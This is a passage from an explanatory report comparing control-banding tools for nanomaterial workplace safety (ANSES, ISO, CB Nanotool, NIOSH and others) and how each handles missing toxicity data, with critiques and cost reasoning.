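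The tree is also less cautious than the phrase "worst-case default" suggests. It applies the worst case to unknown solubility and reactivity, but applies it to toxicity as a whole only when there is neither a parent nor an analogue. An insoluble nanomaterial of unknown reactivity whose parent is in band 1 goes into band 3, even if nobody has tested whether the nanoscale form causes cancer. If a later study found that it did, the material would belong in band 5. The two extra bands are only an estimate of how much more hazardous the nanoscale form could be, and may be too few.

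Long fibres are the exception, because the tree bands them without regard to the parent material. The experts defined them as fibres longer than 5 micrometres, thinner than 3 micrometres and more than three times as long as they are wide. Shorter fibres fall outside this definition. Dunn and colleagues assessed carbon nanotubes that were at most 1 micrometre long, so they entered them in the ANSES tool as "not a fiber". The nanotubes still reached band 5 by another route, but a short nanotube with a benign parent material could end up in a lower band.

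### From the hazard band to the precautions

The ANSES tool combines the hazard band with an "emission potential" band, which depends on the physical form of the material. Solids are in band 1, liquids in band 2, powders in band 3 and aerosols (particles or droplets suspended in a gas) in band 4. Users raise the band if the material or the process will change that form. A crumbly solid moves up two bands because it can turn into powder, and a moderately or very dusty powder moves up one. A solid moves up three if the work creates dust from it.

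The amount of material, the number of workers and the length of the task don't affect this band. The experts left them out because estimates of exposure to nanomaterials were so uncertain. Users consider these factors later, when they plan the controls. A laboratory therefore cannot lower its control band by using less powder, as it can with the CB Nanotool, but it may be able to lower it by buying the material as a liquid suspension.

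ISO does count the amount. Ramos and Almeida (2023), in *Managing Nanomaterials in the Workplace by Using the Control Banding Approach*, reproduce the matrix from its 2014 edition, which has five hazard bands and four exposure bands:

| Hazard band | Exposure band 1 | Exposure band 2 | Exposure band 3 | Exposure band 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no significant risk to health | CB1 | CB1 | CB1 | CB2 |
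| B: slight hazard | CB1 | CB1 | CB2 | CB3 |
| C: moderate hazard | CB2 | CB3 | CB3 | CB4 |
| D: serious hazard | CB3 | CB4 | CB4 | CB5 |
| E: severe hazard | CB4 | CB5 | CB5 | CB5 |

CB1 is general ventilation, and CB2 is local ventilation, such as an extractor hood over a table. CB3 is enclosed ventilation, which includes fume hoods and ventilated booths. CB4 is full containment, such as a glove box, and CB5 adds review by a specialist. This scheme therefore treats a fume hood as a stronger measure than an open extractor hood, while the CB Nanotool puts both in the same category.

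ISO's descriptions of bands A to E correspond closely to ANSES's bands 1 to 5, so the matrix shows how moving to a higher band would change the controls. In exposure band 3, each additional hazard band raises the control by one level. The parent material in the earlier example, in band B, would need local ventilation. The insoluble nanomaterial of unknown reactivity, in band D, would need full containment. The version based on an analogue, in band E, would need full containment and a specialist.

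The steps are less even in exposure band 2, where moving from hazard band B to C raises the requirement by two levels, from general ventilation to a fume hood or other enclosure. A single missing answer can therefore determine whether a company has to buy any equipment.

ISO's matrix requires at least full containment for a material in band E, however small the exposure. ANSES is slightly stricter and puts every band 5 material in the highest control band, with specialist review. The CB Nanotool, by contrast, can allow a fume hood for small tasks.

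Under the ANSES tool, however, a company can ask for a full risk assessment if the recommended controls are impractical or too expensive. An occupational hygienist then examines the case, including the quantities and the existing equipment, and may choose different precautions. The experts assumed that each user would have access to such support, either from a large company's safety office or from a consultant who advises several small firms. Band 5 therefore serves partly to refer users who have run out of information to someone with more expertise.

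### What ISO's specification requires

The ISO text is more general than the ANSES tree. The 2014 edition tells users to assign the hazard band after evaluating all available data, including toxicity, how long the particles persist in the body and how likely they are to reach and settle in the airways. Where there is little or no information, users should make "reasonable worst-case assumptions" and choose precautions to match. ISO also states that its method does not assume any particular material is hazardous and should encourage users to replace assumptions with facts.

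The word "reasonable" leaves room for judgement. But according to Dunn and colleagues, ISO defaults to the highest hazard band when information is lacking, and recommends adding one or more bands when the user relies on data about the parent material. The one-hour limit for dissolving and the single extra bands for an analogue and for unproven reactivity are ANSES's rules, and ISO may not apply them in the same form.

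The two methods also need different evidence. Dunn and colleagues filled in ISO's hazard section with data on acute toxicity, allergic sensitization, mutations, cancer, reproductive harm and other effects, and the most serious effect determined the band. This takes more toxicological knowledge than the other method's yes-or-no questions about solubility and reactivity.

ISO describes two ways of using the bands. In the proactive approach, users ignore any existing controls and work out what the task requires. In the retroactive approach, they include the existing controls in the estimate of exposure and work out how much risk remains. If the remaining risk is too high, they repeat the estimate with other possible controls until it is acceptable. A laboratory that owns a glove box could use the proactive approach to find out whether it needs one, and the retroactive approach to find out whether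 it is enough.

The main changes ISO lists for the second edition, published in February 2026, are new examples in the annexes, updated web links and added sources for hazard data. None concerns the matrix or the treatment of missing information. An annex in the first edition set out the exposure formula of Stoffenmanager, a Dutch banding tool. The new annexes describe a method from Malaysia's Department of Occupational Safety and Health, one from the French cosmetics industry, and the international system for classifying health hazards.

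The new introduction also suggests matching the tool to the material. If an industry uses a nanomaterial often and its harmful effects are well described, a "light approach" may be enough even though the hazard is not completely identified. A rarely used material that laboratories can characterize calls for a more complex tool. The light approach is sensible if the known effects cover the main risks, but frequent use alone is not evidence of safety, especially for diseases that take years to appear.

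Both editions limit the method to health risks at work under normal or reasonably predictable conditions, including maintenance and cleaning but not accidents. Control banding is not meant for safety management, environmental protection or transport. For example, ISO warns that many nanoparticle powders could explode as dust clouds, but a hazard band based on toxicity does not measure that risk. The 2014 edition adds that the tool is designed for inhalation exposure, and it leaves skin and eye protection to another part of the standard.

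The method also requires more expertise than its simple grid suggests. ISO wrote the first edition to give businesses and research organizations an easy, practical approach, but the second edition says that users "must have proven skills in chemical risk prevention" and know the risks of the type of material in question. They also need training in control banding tools. Unlike COSHH Essentials, ISO's version is hard for a small firm to apply properly without hiring a hygienist, because someone has to decide which worst-case assumptions are reasonable.

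### Nanomaterials that the data sheets did not mention

Ramos and Almeida applied ISO's method at a Portuguese company that finishes knitted fabrics. The company used two products containing nanomaterials, a mosquito repellent and an antibacterial finish. Both arrived in cans as suspensions in water. Four workers opened the cans, weighed and mixed the chemicals, and ran the stenter, a machine that stretches the fabric and sets the finish with heat.

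Neither the product information nor the safety data sheets explicitly mentioned nanomaterials in the products. The suppliers had disclosed their presence only indirectly, and one kept the rest of the composition secret. A company that relied on the sheets would have answered "no" to the first question in the ANSES tree and never reached its precautionary steps. A default for unknown properties protects workers only if somebody knows a nanomaterial is present. Since January 2023, EU rules have required suppliers to include information about nanoscale forms in these sheets.

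Ramos and Almeida based each product's hazard band on its ordinary hazard statements. The mosquito repellent could cause serious eye irritation, so they put it in band B. The antibacterial finish could cause serious eye damage and was harmful if swallowed or inhaled, so they put it in band C. They chose exposure band 2 for most tasks, because the workers handled more than a litre of liquid but were unlikely to create an aerosol. They chose exposure band 1 for work at the stenter.

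They do not mention adding a band for the nanomaterials. The table below shows the published results and those ISO's matrix would give if each product moved up two bands for unknown solubility and reactivity, as in the ANSES tree.

| Product and task | Published result | With two extra hazard bands |
|---|---|---|
| Mosquito repellent, opening to mixing | B, general ventilation (CB1) | D, full containment (CB4) |
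| Mosquito repellent, stenter | B, general ventilation (CB1) | D, enclosed ventilation (CB3) |
| Antibacterial finish, opening to mixing | C, enclosed ventilation (CB3) | E, containment and specialist review (CB5) |
| Antibacterial finish, stenter | C, local ventilation (CB2) | E, full containment (CB4) |

The treatment of unknowns changes the level of control by two or three in every row. Neither column is clearly right. The published band for the mosquito repellent depends on eye irritation, which is weak evidence about the danger of inhaling nanoparticles, and the 2014 specification was designed for inhalation. But a glove box or closed system seems excessive for weighing a liquid that is unlikely to form an aerosol.

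Cost was also a problem in this case. The company already provided glasses, gloves, protective clothing and masks, and had adopted every measure recommended for the mosquito repellent. For the antibacterial finish, it postponed the measures that needed more investment. Moving both products up two bands would have added to the equipment it still had to buy.

### How three other tools treat missing information

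Stoffenmanager Nano, a web tool from the Netherlands, also uses a decision tree to assess hazard. *Needs and challenges for assessing the environmental impacts of engineered nanomaterials (ENMs)* describes its five hazard categories, from A (lowest) to E (highest), with persistent nanofibres in E. The tool gives guidance on the category for 19 common nanomaterials. For others, the user starts from the parent material. Dunn and colleagues report that the tool defaults to the highest category if the parent's hazard is unknown.

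This default can place an unknown material above one with evidence of harm. In the results table that Dunn and colleagues published, silica, whose hazardous properties they had entered as unknown, is in category E. Titanium dioxide, which they had entered as carcinogenic but not mutagenic, is in category D. (Their discussion says that titanium dioxide was in the tool's highest hazard class, which does not match the table.)

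Stoffenmanager Nano then combines the hazard with a detailed estimate of exposure, based partly on the size and ventilation of the room. It assigns a high, medium or low priority for action instead of a particular control. An unknown material therefore moves towards the top of a company's to-do list, but the company may still deal with more urgent or easier cases first.

The Swiss Precautionary Matrix, which two federal offices developed, gives only a warning. It covers risks to workers, consumers and the environment, and a score above 20 means the company should take precautions specific to nanomaterials. The hazard part depends mainly on the material's chemical reactivity and on how long it remains stable in the body or the environment. Dunn and colleagues answered "not known" to both questions for all six of their materials, and every score came out above 20. So missing answers don't prevent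 a warning, but it is unclear from these scores whether the tool gives them the maximum number of points or fewer.

The matrix is also unusual in recording the user's ignorance separately from the hazard rating. Its form, as Liguori and colleagues list it, has questions on whether the origin of the starting materials is known, whether the supplier has provided enough information, how accurately the user knows the material and whether the later users are known.

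The GoodNanoGuide, an online handbook, rates hazard mainly by how little is known about a material. Its table, which nanoHUB presents as an example of how control banding might work, has three hazard groups. The numbers in the cells stand for general ventilation with protective equipment (1), engineering controls or respirators (2), containment (3) and specialist advice (4).

| Hazard group and length of exposure | Bound in a solid | Could be released | Free particles |
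|---|---|---|---|
| A: known to be inert, short | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A, medium | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A, long | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B: reactivity or function understood, short | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B, medium | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B, long | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| C: properties unknown, short | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| C, medium | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| C, long | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Moving from "understood" to "unknown" raises the precaution by one level in eight of the nine combinations. But well-understood materials known to be dangerous have no group of their own, and go into group B with everything else that is understood but not inert.

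As a result, carbon nanotubes were placed in a lower group than less-studied materials when Dunn and colleagues applied the table in 2018. NIOSH had published a detailed review of the nanotubes, so they went into group B and needed containment. Titanium dioxide, a possible carcinogen, also went into group B. Silica, silver, graphene and nanocellulose (very fine plant fibres) went into group C because little was known about their effects, and the table called for specialist advice.

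Some types of carbon nanotubes had caused asbestos-like damage in mice. Yet under this table, research that confirms a danger can lower the precautions, because the danger is no longer unknown. The table could avoid this and keep its strict default for unknown materials by adding a fourth group for known serious hazards, with precautions at least as strict as those for group C.

### For and against assuming the worst

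Asbestos is the best-known precedent for strict defaults. The diseases it causes usually appear decades after exposure, so a company that improves its ventilation only after workers fall ill will be far too late. Because lung scarring is permanent and an unneeded glove box can be put back into storage, a precaution can be worthwhile even if the material is probably harmless.

Suppose containment costs 10,000 dollars a year more than a fume hood, and the illness it guards against does harm worth 1 million dollars. Containment is worth the money if it lowers the yearly chance of that illness by more than one percentage point. The company can therefore justify containment without believing that the powder is toxic, as long as it cannot rule out a modest risk.

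The asbestos precedent supports some defaults more strongly than others. For long, thin fibres that persist in the lungs, there is direct evidence from asbestos and from animal tests of carbon nanotubes. ANSES's experts also relied on a widely held view that such fibres should be treated as asbestos until evidence shows otherwise. For a compact particle with no data, the precedent shows how much harm a delay can do, but it does not make the particle more likely to be toxic.

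Strict defaults can also create an incentive to test, as the CB Nanotool's developers claimed for their own rule. The ANSES tree creates this incentive unless the material is so far up the scale that one good result makes no difference. Dunn and colleagues make the same argument for strict defaults. They regard a high level of control as protective and conclude that the tools generally give prudent guidance.

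But they warn that tools that do not distinguish between hazards on the basis of the available data "may not be sufficient for decision-making". The ANSES tool and ISO's method both gave the maximum level of control to all six materials, from amorphous silica to carbon nanotubes, so a laboratory with only one glove box could not use these results to decide which of the six powders to handle in it.

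Detail is lost because of the way the bands add up. For an insoluble nanomaterial of unknown reactivity, the five starting bands lead to only three different results, and only two if the user starts from an analogue. In the calculation above, the company could decide about each powder separately. With a limited budget, it also has to compare the powders, and the default removes the differences it needs to do that.

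Specialists' time is also limited, and if most nanomaterials end up in the highest band, most of them need expert review. ANSES's experts expected the extra work to be moderate because many cases would be similar and specialists could reuse information they had already collected. That is plausible for a large company that uses similar materials at many sites, but less so for a research laboratory that makes a new material every few months.

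These objections apply more to treating the default as a final answer than to using it temporarily. ISO could keep the strict precautions for unknown materials and still help users set priorities by labelling each band E result "E, confirmed" or "E, assumed". Workers would get the same protection in both cases, and the laboratory would know which powders were worth testing.

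## The case for measuring before banding

Labelling a result "assumed" would not satisfy critics who object to assigning the band at all. They point out that missing data reflect the limits of the investigator's knowledge, not a property of the material. Suppose two laboratories buy the same powder, and only one has found a study showing that it does not cause cancer. In the CB Nanotool, the laboratory with the study enters 0 points for carcinogenicity and the other enters 4.5, although the powder is equally dangerous in both.

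A score can also make a guess look like an assessment. Paik and colleagues gave the drying of uranium dioxide a severity score of 66.25, which looks precise, but 41.25 of those points came from unanswered questions.

Rachael Jones and Mark Nicas of the University of California, Berkeley, found a similar problem with COSHH Essentials. In *Evaluation of COSHH Essentials for Vapor Degreasing and Bag Filling Operations* (2006), they looked up 19 substances that factories packed into bags and found officially assigned risk phrases for only four. Substances lacked phrases for different reasons. Starch dust had no known health effects. Freon, a degreasing solvent, can disturb the heart's rhythm, but it was unclear which phrase applied. Jones and Nicas found no toxicity studies for oiled sulphur compounds. All three ended up in hazard group A, the lowest.

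This objection is a good argument against recording ignorance of a powder's toxicity as if it were a property of the powder, but a weaker argument against taking precautions. Anyone choosing between a fume hood and a glove box has to act on what they know, and two people with different information can reasonably take different precautions with the same powder.

### Kromhout's criticism

Hans Kromhout, an exposure scientist at Utrecht University, objects mainly to skipping exposure measurement. Zalk and colleagues cite a 2002 article of his among the criticisms of control banding. He returned to the subject in *Hygiene Without Numbers* (Kromhout, 2016) after seeing a presentation with that title on the programme of a meeting with Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). He called the idea COSHH Essentials "in a new wineskin".

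Kromhout argues that a guidance sheet treats exposure as fixed, while real exposure changes from minute to minute, shift to shift and season to season. People who do the same job in the same place often have considerably different average exposures. He also says that workplaces hardly ever achieve the protection that simple rules assume, such as a tenfold reduction in exposure from local exhaust and a hundredfold reduction from full enclosure.

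He concedes that banding works in "dire circumstances", where any control would be an improvement. But most European workers are in what he calls the grey bands, where simple guidance can be too weak to protect them or so strict that it sharply raises employers' costs. The same variability means that a single air sample can mislead, so he recommends measuring repeatedly with cheaper, handier instruments.

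Griffin and Curran (2016) replied for the HSE in *Response to Article by Prof. Hans Kromhout, Hygiene Without Numbers*. By Kromhout's account, they said that he had misunderstood the presentation and that the HSE based its guidance on workplace studies with substantial measurement. Their example was a programme for vehicle spray painters, in which biological monitoring showed lower exposure after the HSE held safety awareness days.

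In *Reply to the Letter by Dr Peter Griffin and Prof. Andrew Curran*, Kromhout (2017) found a flaw in that evidence. The researchers had offered a second test only to workers whose first result was positive, and 83% of the first samples were too low to quantify. Results vary from day to day, so a group chosen for its high first results will usually have lower ones the second time, even if nothing in the workshop has changed (regression to the mean).

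Kromhout's own example is a monitoring programme in the European minerals industry, which has collected 28,000 measurements of dust and crystalline silica since 2000. Average exposure fell to a quarter of its starting level in 15 years. The programme has no control group either, so some of the fall may have had other causes. A randomized experiment with pig farmers is better evidence for his view. Telling the farmers their measured dust levels reduced their exposure, even without extensive new equipment.

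But the minerals industry already knew that silica damages the lungs, and it had exposure limits to compare its results with. A hygienist who measures how much powder from an untested nanomaterial is in the air can answer Kromhout's question about exposure, but still won't know how much is too much.

### Jones and Nicas's test of the safety margins

COSHH Essentials has numerical targets behind its grid, although it does not show them to users. Each hazard group from A to D corresponds to a range of air concentrations that the recommended equipment should achieve. Jones and Nicas (2006), in *Margins of Safety Provided by COSHH Essentials and the ILO Chemical Control Toolkit*, compared these targets with the doses that had harmed laboratory animals:

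margin = concentration that harmed animals, averaged over 8 hours ÷ highest concentration the target range allows

A margin of 100 means that the target allows workers to breathe up to a hundredth of the harmful concentration, and a margin below 1 means that it allows them to breathe a higher concentration than the animals did. Jones and Nicas calculated the smallest margin for each group, using the most toxic substance that could belong to it.

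For example, group C can include a substance that damages rats' organs when they breathe 25 milligrams per cubic metre for six hours a day over 90 days. Averaged over eight hours, that is 18.75 milligrams per cubic metre. If the substance is a dust, the target allows up to 0.1 milligrams per cubic metre, so the margin is about 190. If it is a vapour with a molecular weight of 100, the target allows 5 parts per million, or about 20 milligrams per cubic metre, so the margin is about 0.9.

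| Hazard group and effect in animals | Minimal margin, vapours | Minimal margin, dusts and mists |
|---|---|---|
| A: death after one exposure | Below 10 | 250 |
| B: death after one exposure | Below 10 | 500 |
| C: death after one exposure | 5 to 25 | 1,250 |
| C: organ damage after repeated exposure | Below 10, and below 1 for heavier molecules | 190 |

Only the margins for vapours were always below 100, although the article's abstract says that all the margins were. The scheme did much better for dusts and mists, the forms in which nanomaterials usually reach workers' lungs. Jones and Nicas still considered its margins small. The US Environmental Protection Agency's method would divide the harmful dose from the same kind of 90-day study by 10,000 to set a safe level for the general public.

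An earlier check had been more favourable to the scheme. Among 111 substances with health-based British exposure limits, only two had a limit below the scheme's target range. Jones and Nicas replied that the result might show only that the targets reproduce existing practice, since cost and technical feasibility also influence exposure limits.

Nobody can calculate the margin for a material placed in a band by assumption, because its harmful dose is unknown. The target may be a thousand times too strict or ten times too lenient.

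### Whether the equipment met the targets

In their other study, Jones and Nicas used air samples that NIOSH collected between 1981 and 2002 at 34 sites that cleaned metal with solvent vapour and 22 that filled bags, mostly with powders. They counted two kinds of error, calling a sample "under-controlled" if the concentration exceeded the target even though control equipment was present, and "over-controlled" if it met the target without the equipment that COSHH Essentials would have required.

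| Operation | Under-controlled | Over-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Vapour degreasing | 139 of 179 samples (78%) | 102 of 167 samples (61%) |
| Bag filling | 76 of 159 samples (48%) | 3 of 36 samples (8%) |

These figures overstate the scheme's failures, because many sites had weaker equipment than it recommends. At degreasing tanks with the recommended type of equipment, 34 of 62 samples (55%) exceeded the target. The rate was 79% for local exhaust and 17% for containment, so the stronger category protected better. NIOSH had not chosen the sites or days at random, and its reports often did not record how well the ventilation worked. In a German study that Jones and Nicas cite, only 5% to 7% of samples taken where workers handled powders under local exhaust exceeded the target.

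Jones and Nicas concluded that installing the recommended equipment without telling users the target permits "a false sense of health protection". They wanted the scheme to publish its targets and explain how to check the equipment against them. Supporters of banding accept much of this. Zalk and Nelson acknowledge the high rate of under-control errors. IOHA (2010), the international association of occupational hygienists, calls for checking banding's exposure estimates against traditional measurements. ISHN's *NIOSH answers FAQs about Control banding* concludes from the degreasing results that air monitoring should follow the installation of new controls.

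This evidence strongly supports measuring after the equipment is in place, but gives less support to measuring before choosing any equipment, since workers would be exposed in the meantime.

### The reply from supporters of banding

Companies work with new materials whether or not anyone has measured them, and for most small firms the alternative to a rough band may be no assessment. Zalk and colleagues cite a survey in which 65% of companies working with engineered nanomaterials did no risk assessment. Some of Kromhout's own figures also support this argument. In a British study he cites, only 3.6% of companies that probably used certain hazardous chemicals had any relevant exposure measurements.

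The CB Nanotool's developers also reply that nobody yet knows which property of the particles to measure, and that the instruments are biased. Zalk and colleagues therefore suggest that banding may be better than traditional methods for nanoparticles. They still recommend measuring for specific purposes, such as finding out how dusty a task is.

Part of this reply has become outdated since 2009. *25 years of research and regulation* (Rasmussen, Sayre and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) now has standard test methods for the size and surface area of nanomaterials, and has adapted its 28-day and 90-day inhalation tests for them. A standard method for dustiness is still in preparation. Laboratories can now reliably answer some questions that the CB Nanotool's first users had to leave as "unknown". But being able to measure surface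 area well does not show that it is the best predictor of harm, so the dispute over what to measure in the air continues.

### NIOSH's occupational exposure banding

NIOSH has developed a middle course that involves checking whether there are enough data before assigning a band. *The NIOSH Occupational Exposure Banding Process for Chemical Risk Management* (Lentz, Seaton and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a starting point for substances without exposure limits. About 1,000 of the more than 85,000 chemicals on the US commercial inventory have a limit from an authoritative body.

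The result is a range of air concentrations instead of a type of equipment. For dusts, band A covers concentrations above 10,000 micrograms per cubic metre, and each further band is ten times stricter, down to 10 micrograms or less in band E. This gives users the explicit target that Jones and Nicas wanted, and they can check their equipment against it.

The process has three tiers:

1. In Tier 1, the user looks up the substance's standard hazard codes, which lead to band C, D or E. A substance with no codes gets no band, and the user goes on to Tier 2.
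2. In Tier 2, the user searches recommended databases for nine kinds of health effect, assigns a band for each effect with data, and adds up a separate score for how much information exists. If that score is at least 30, the strictest of the bands applies.
3. If the score is below 30, the substance goes to Tier 3, where an expert searches the scientific literature and judges the studies directly.

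*The Tier 2 Occupational Exposure Banding Process*, a NIOSH draft of the criteria, sets out the scores. The final report lowered the score for skin allergy from 10 to 5.

| Health effect | Points if acceptable data exist |
|---|---|
| Cancer | 20 or 30, depending on the type of data |
| Reproductive or developmental harm | 30 |
| Organ damage from repeated exposure | 30 |
| Genetic damage | 5 |
| Respiratory allergy | 5 |
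| Skin allergy | 5 |
| Death from a short exposure | 5 |
| Skin irritation or corrosion | 5 |
| Eye irritation or damage | 5 |

A missing study scores 0 and, except for some cancer data, a study that finds no harm earns as many points as one that finds serious harm. The points therefore measure only how much is known about the substance, separately from the bands, which measure how dangerous it appears to be. This separation addresses the critics' first objection. In the CB Nanotool, by contrast, missing information and evidence of harm both add points to the same total.

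The threshold has one exception. If any health effect leads to band E, the substance goes into that band even if its information score is below 30. Limited evidence can therefore put a substance in the strictest band, but not in a lenient one.

NIOSH chose the threshold of 30 by professional judgement, intending to require data on at least one of the more serious effects. But the six effects worth 5 points each also add up to 30, so a substance could qualify with no data on cancer, reproduction or long-term organ damage. Once a substance reaches the threshold, missing studies no longer count against it. One reassuring study of long-term organ damage is worth 30 points, so a substance could get a lenient band even if nobody has tested whether it causes cancer.

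Lentz and colleagues compared the bands with existing exposure limits. The band included the limit or was stricter for 91% of 606 substances in Tier 1 and 98% of more than 130 substances in Tier 2. A rule that put every substance in band E would have scored 100%, so a high score doesn't by itself show that the bands are accurate. The substances also had enough data for someone to have set a limit, so the comparison provides little evidence about poorly studied ones.

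A new nanomaterial with no toxicity studies would go to Tier 3, where the expert would have almost nothing to read. The material would not get an invented score, but the laboratory would have no precaution to follow unless the expert borrowed data from a similar material. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, NIOSH advises users who have data only from the larger form of the substance to move the nanomaterial up one band, which makes the target ten times stricter. Nanoscale fibres and tubes always need a Tier 3 assessment. NIOSH therefore also relies on a default when data on the nanoscale form are missing, and its one-band increase resembles the increases in the ANSES tree.

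NIOSH has been working on a method with more evidence behind it, described in *Approaches to Developing Occupational Exposure Limits or Bands for Engineered Nanomaterials* (2021), a draft that was open for public comment until 13 September 2021. The method uses lung studies in rodents to sort nanomaterials into groups of similar hazard, then tries to predict a new material's group from its physical and chemical properties alone. NIOSH asked reviewers whether nanomaterials need a sixth band, F, in addition to the existing five.

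More than five years later, the report is still a draft. NIOSH's *Peer Review Plan for Engineered Nanomaterials Document*, a web page updated on 28 October 2026, describes it as a draft, and the public docket lists no final version.

### Accepting no exposure

Some companies in the Netherlands avoid judging a material's hazard by refusing any exposure until the hazard is known, according to an expert cited by Zalk and colleagues in 2009. This was the expert's impression from talking to many companies, not a survey result, but Zalk and colleagues heard similar opinions at two international conferences.

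The reasoning is that the powder's hazard band does not matter if nobody breathes it. A laboratory that handles a few milligrams and already owns a glove box can follow the rule at little cost.

Eliminating exposure is much harder for a factory. Kromhout, a critic of control banding, thought that enclosing every source of exposure would be economically disastrous. A company also cannot prove that exposure is zero, because ordinary air contains nanoparticles from other sources and every instrument has a detection limit. In practice, "no exposure" has to mean "no more than the background", which someone has to measure.

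### Is 75% a probability?

The two sides disagree about how to score an unknown. On cancer, the CB Nanotool gives a nanomaterial 6 points for a "yes", 0 for a "no" and 4.5 for an unknown. If the chance that the nanomaterial causes cancer is *p*, its expected score is 6*p*, which equals 4.5 only when *p* is 75%.

Treating the 75% figure as a probability would require evidence that about three in four untested nanomaterials cause cancer. The developers offer none, and chose 75% to fit the boundary between two bands. A count of past test results would not establish that proportion either, because researchers tend to test the materials they already suspect.

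The same reading gives an implausible result for the five health effects together. If each had an independent 75% chance of being present, only about one unknown nanomaterial in a thousand would have none of them (0.25⁵ ≈ 0.001). The effects are not independent, since genetic damage can lead to cancer, but the chance of having none still could not exceed 25%.

The figure is easier to defend as a mixture of belief and caution. A developer might think the chance of harm is 10% and still want a high score, because missing a carcinogen is worse than buying an unnecessary glove box. Critics can fairly reply that the developer should then state the two judgements separately, so that others can challenge each one.

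### The unequal costs of the two errors

Suppose a laboratory has a fume hood but could use a glove box instead for an extra $5,000. If the powder is harmful, working in the hood will cause $200,000 of harm, and the glove box will prevent all of it.

| Choice | Cost if the powder is harmful | Cost if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Fume hood | 200,000 | 0 |
| Glove box | 5,000 | 5,000 |

As in the earlier comparison of containment with a fume hood, the precaution can be worth taking even if the powder is probably harmless. Here the threshold is a 2.5% chance of harm (5,000 ÷ 200,000). The laboratory would make the same choice at 10% as at 75%, so it only has to judge whether the chance is at least 2.5%.

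Comparing only the worst outcomes does not remove the need for that judgement. The glove box can cost at most 5,000 dollars and the hood can cost 200,000, so on this comparison a cautious laboratory buys the glove box. This is close to the reasoning behind the no-exposure position. But the same reasoning would also justify weighing table sugar in a glove box, since anyone can imagine an undiscovered disease. The laboratory doesn't do this because it believes such a disease is very unlikely, which is a judgement of probability. Unequal costs only allow it to use a rough minimum probability instead of a precise one.

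The precise figure matters again when equipment is scarce. Suppose the laboratory can afford only one glove box and has a second powder, known to be harmful, that would cause $100,000 of harm in the hood. If the unknown powder has a 75% chance of being harmful, its expected harm is $150,000 and it should get the glove box. If the chance is 10%, its expected harm is $20,000 and the known hazard should get the glove box. In that case, an inflated score could put the unknown powder in the glove box instead and leave workers exposed to the greater danger.

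Suppose that in the example a toxicity study takes a year, and a year's work in the hood has a 10% chance of causing the 200,000 dollars of harm. Using the hood until the result arrives then has an expected cost of 20,000 dollars, while using the glove box for that year costs 5,000. So the laboratory should use the glove box now, and order the study if the result could save it enough money later.

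The calculation still assumes that the glove box works. If it prevents only a fifth of the harm because of leaks and poor technique, it is worth buying only when the chance of harm is above 12.5%, five times the earlier figure. The evidence from Kromhout and from Jones and Nicas is most useful here because it shows that equipment often performs worse than its category suggests. Hygienists can measure how much a glove box reduces the dust in the air long before toxicologists know how toxic the dust is.

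## How the recommended precautions compare with measurements and expert judgement

According to Dunn and colleagues, the CB Nanotool has been tested more thoroughly than any other banding tool for nanomaterials. Its developers did much of that testing. They first compared its recommendations with the precautions that hygienists had already chosen, and air sampling came later.

### Agreement with the hygienists' choices

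The 2008 trial covered five operations, four at Livermore and one at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center. The existing controls matched the tool's recommendation in three of the five. The group growing carbon nanotubes used an enclosed furnace where the tool required only a fume hood, and the group milling ceramics used a fume hood where the tool required containment. Paik and colleagues counted the nanotube operation as consistent with the tool and described the overall result as further validation.

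Zalk and colleagues added 27 operations in 2009. The tool's recommendation matched the existing controls in 16, was stricter in 8 and was weaker in 3. Their list of operations gives this breakdown:

| Existing control | Tool: general ventilation | Tool: fume hood or local exhaust | Tool: containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ventilation (14 operations) | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Fume hood or local exhaust (11) | 2 | 9 | 0 |
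| Containment (2) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The tool matched the hygienists in 16 of 27 operations, which is a modest result because assigning the same number of each control at random would have produced about 12 matches. Zalk and colleagues put more weight on the tool's tendency to err on the safe side, since it recommended at least as much protection as the hygienists in 24 operations. But requiring a fume hood for every operation would have done so in 25. The trial also provides little evidence about the upper half of the scale, because the tool recommended containment only once and never recommended specialist advice.

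Four of the eight stricter recommendations were for handling waste. The hygienists had relied on general ventilation for these tasks, but the tool required a fume hood. The form describes the nanomaterials only as "various", so unknown properties probably accounted for much of the severity score. Scoring unknown properties as a hazard may be an advantage here, because people who handle mixed waste often don't know what is in it.

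The three weaker recommendations matter more for safety. In one case, the laboratory cut, ground and polished samples of seven materials, including carbon nanotubes, in a fume hood, but the tool would have allowed general ventilation. The assessors rated the seven materials together as medium severity, although they rated nanotubes as high severity in all four operations that used nanotubes alone. They also rated exposure as extremely unlikely, which may be right for wet polishing, but they gave a single rating for all the tasks. In another case, the tool would have allowed general ventilation for preparing samples of nanopowders and aerogels, contrary to NIOSH's advice.

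Agreement with experts is weak evidence. Zalk and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had taken measurements before choosing the original controls, so the hygienists were also relying on judgement. The hygienists and the tool's developers had read the same guidance and early toxicity studies. If those sources underestimated a hazard, both groups would make the same mistake and their recommendations would still match. One of the assessors who filled in the form had also helped to build the tool, so the assessors were not independent.

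Zalk and colleagues suggest that where no exposure limit exists, the tool's structured questions may be more valuable than an expert's opinion. That is possible, but then the tool cannot be judged by whether it agrees with experts. When they disagree, either could be wrong, and deciding between them requires outside evidence.

By 2018 the developers had compared the tool's recommendation with the existing control for 36 operations. The recommendation matched the existing control in 21 cases, was stricter in 9 and was weaker in 6. Livermore has since made the tool mandatory, so the existing control for a new operation there will usually be the one the tool recommended, and new operations there can no longer provide this kind of evidence.

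### Air sampling at Berkeley and Livermore

Air samples can show whether a precaution keeps particles away from workers. In a 2018 presentation, Zalk and colleagues reported results from two national laboratories in California. At Lawrence Berkeley, a third party sampled 21 activities. The presentation cites a 2010 report by the laboratory and RJ Lee Group, an outside firm. At Lawrence Livermore, where the tool's developers work, "experienced" industrial hygienists sampled 22 activities.

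The Livermore hygienists placed particle counters and filters near the source of the nanomaterial, in the worker's breathing zone, and away from the work to measure the background. The background reading is essential because the counters include nanoparticles already in the air along with the engineered ones. Laboratory analysis of the filters can distinguish the two.

The developers concluded that the tool's recommendations protected workers adequately at both sites. At Berkeley, the measurements suggested that weaker controls would have been acceptable for 3 of the 21 activities. At Livermore, the tool's recommendation matched the existing control for 12 activities, was stricter for 9 and weaker for 1.

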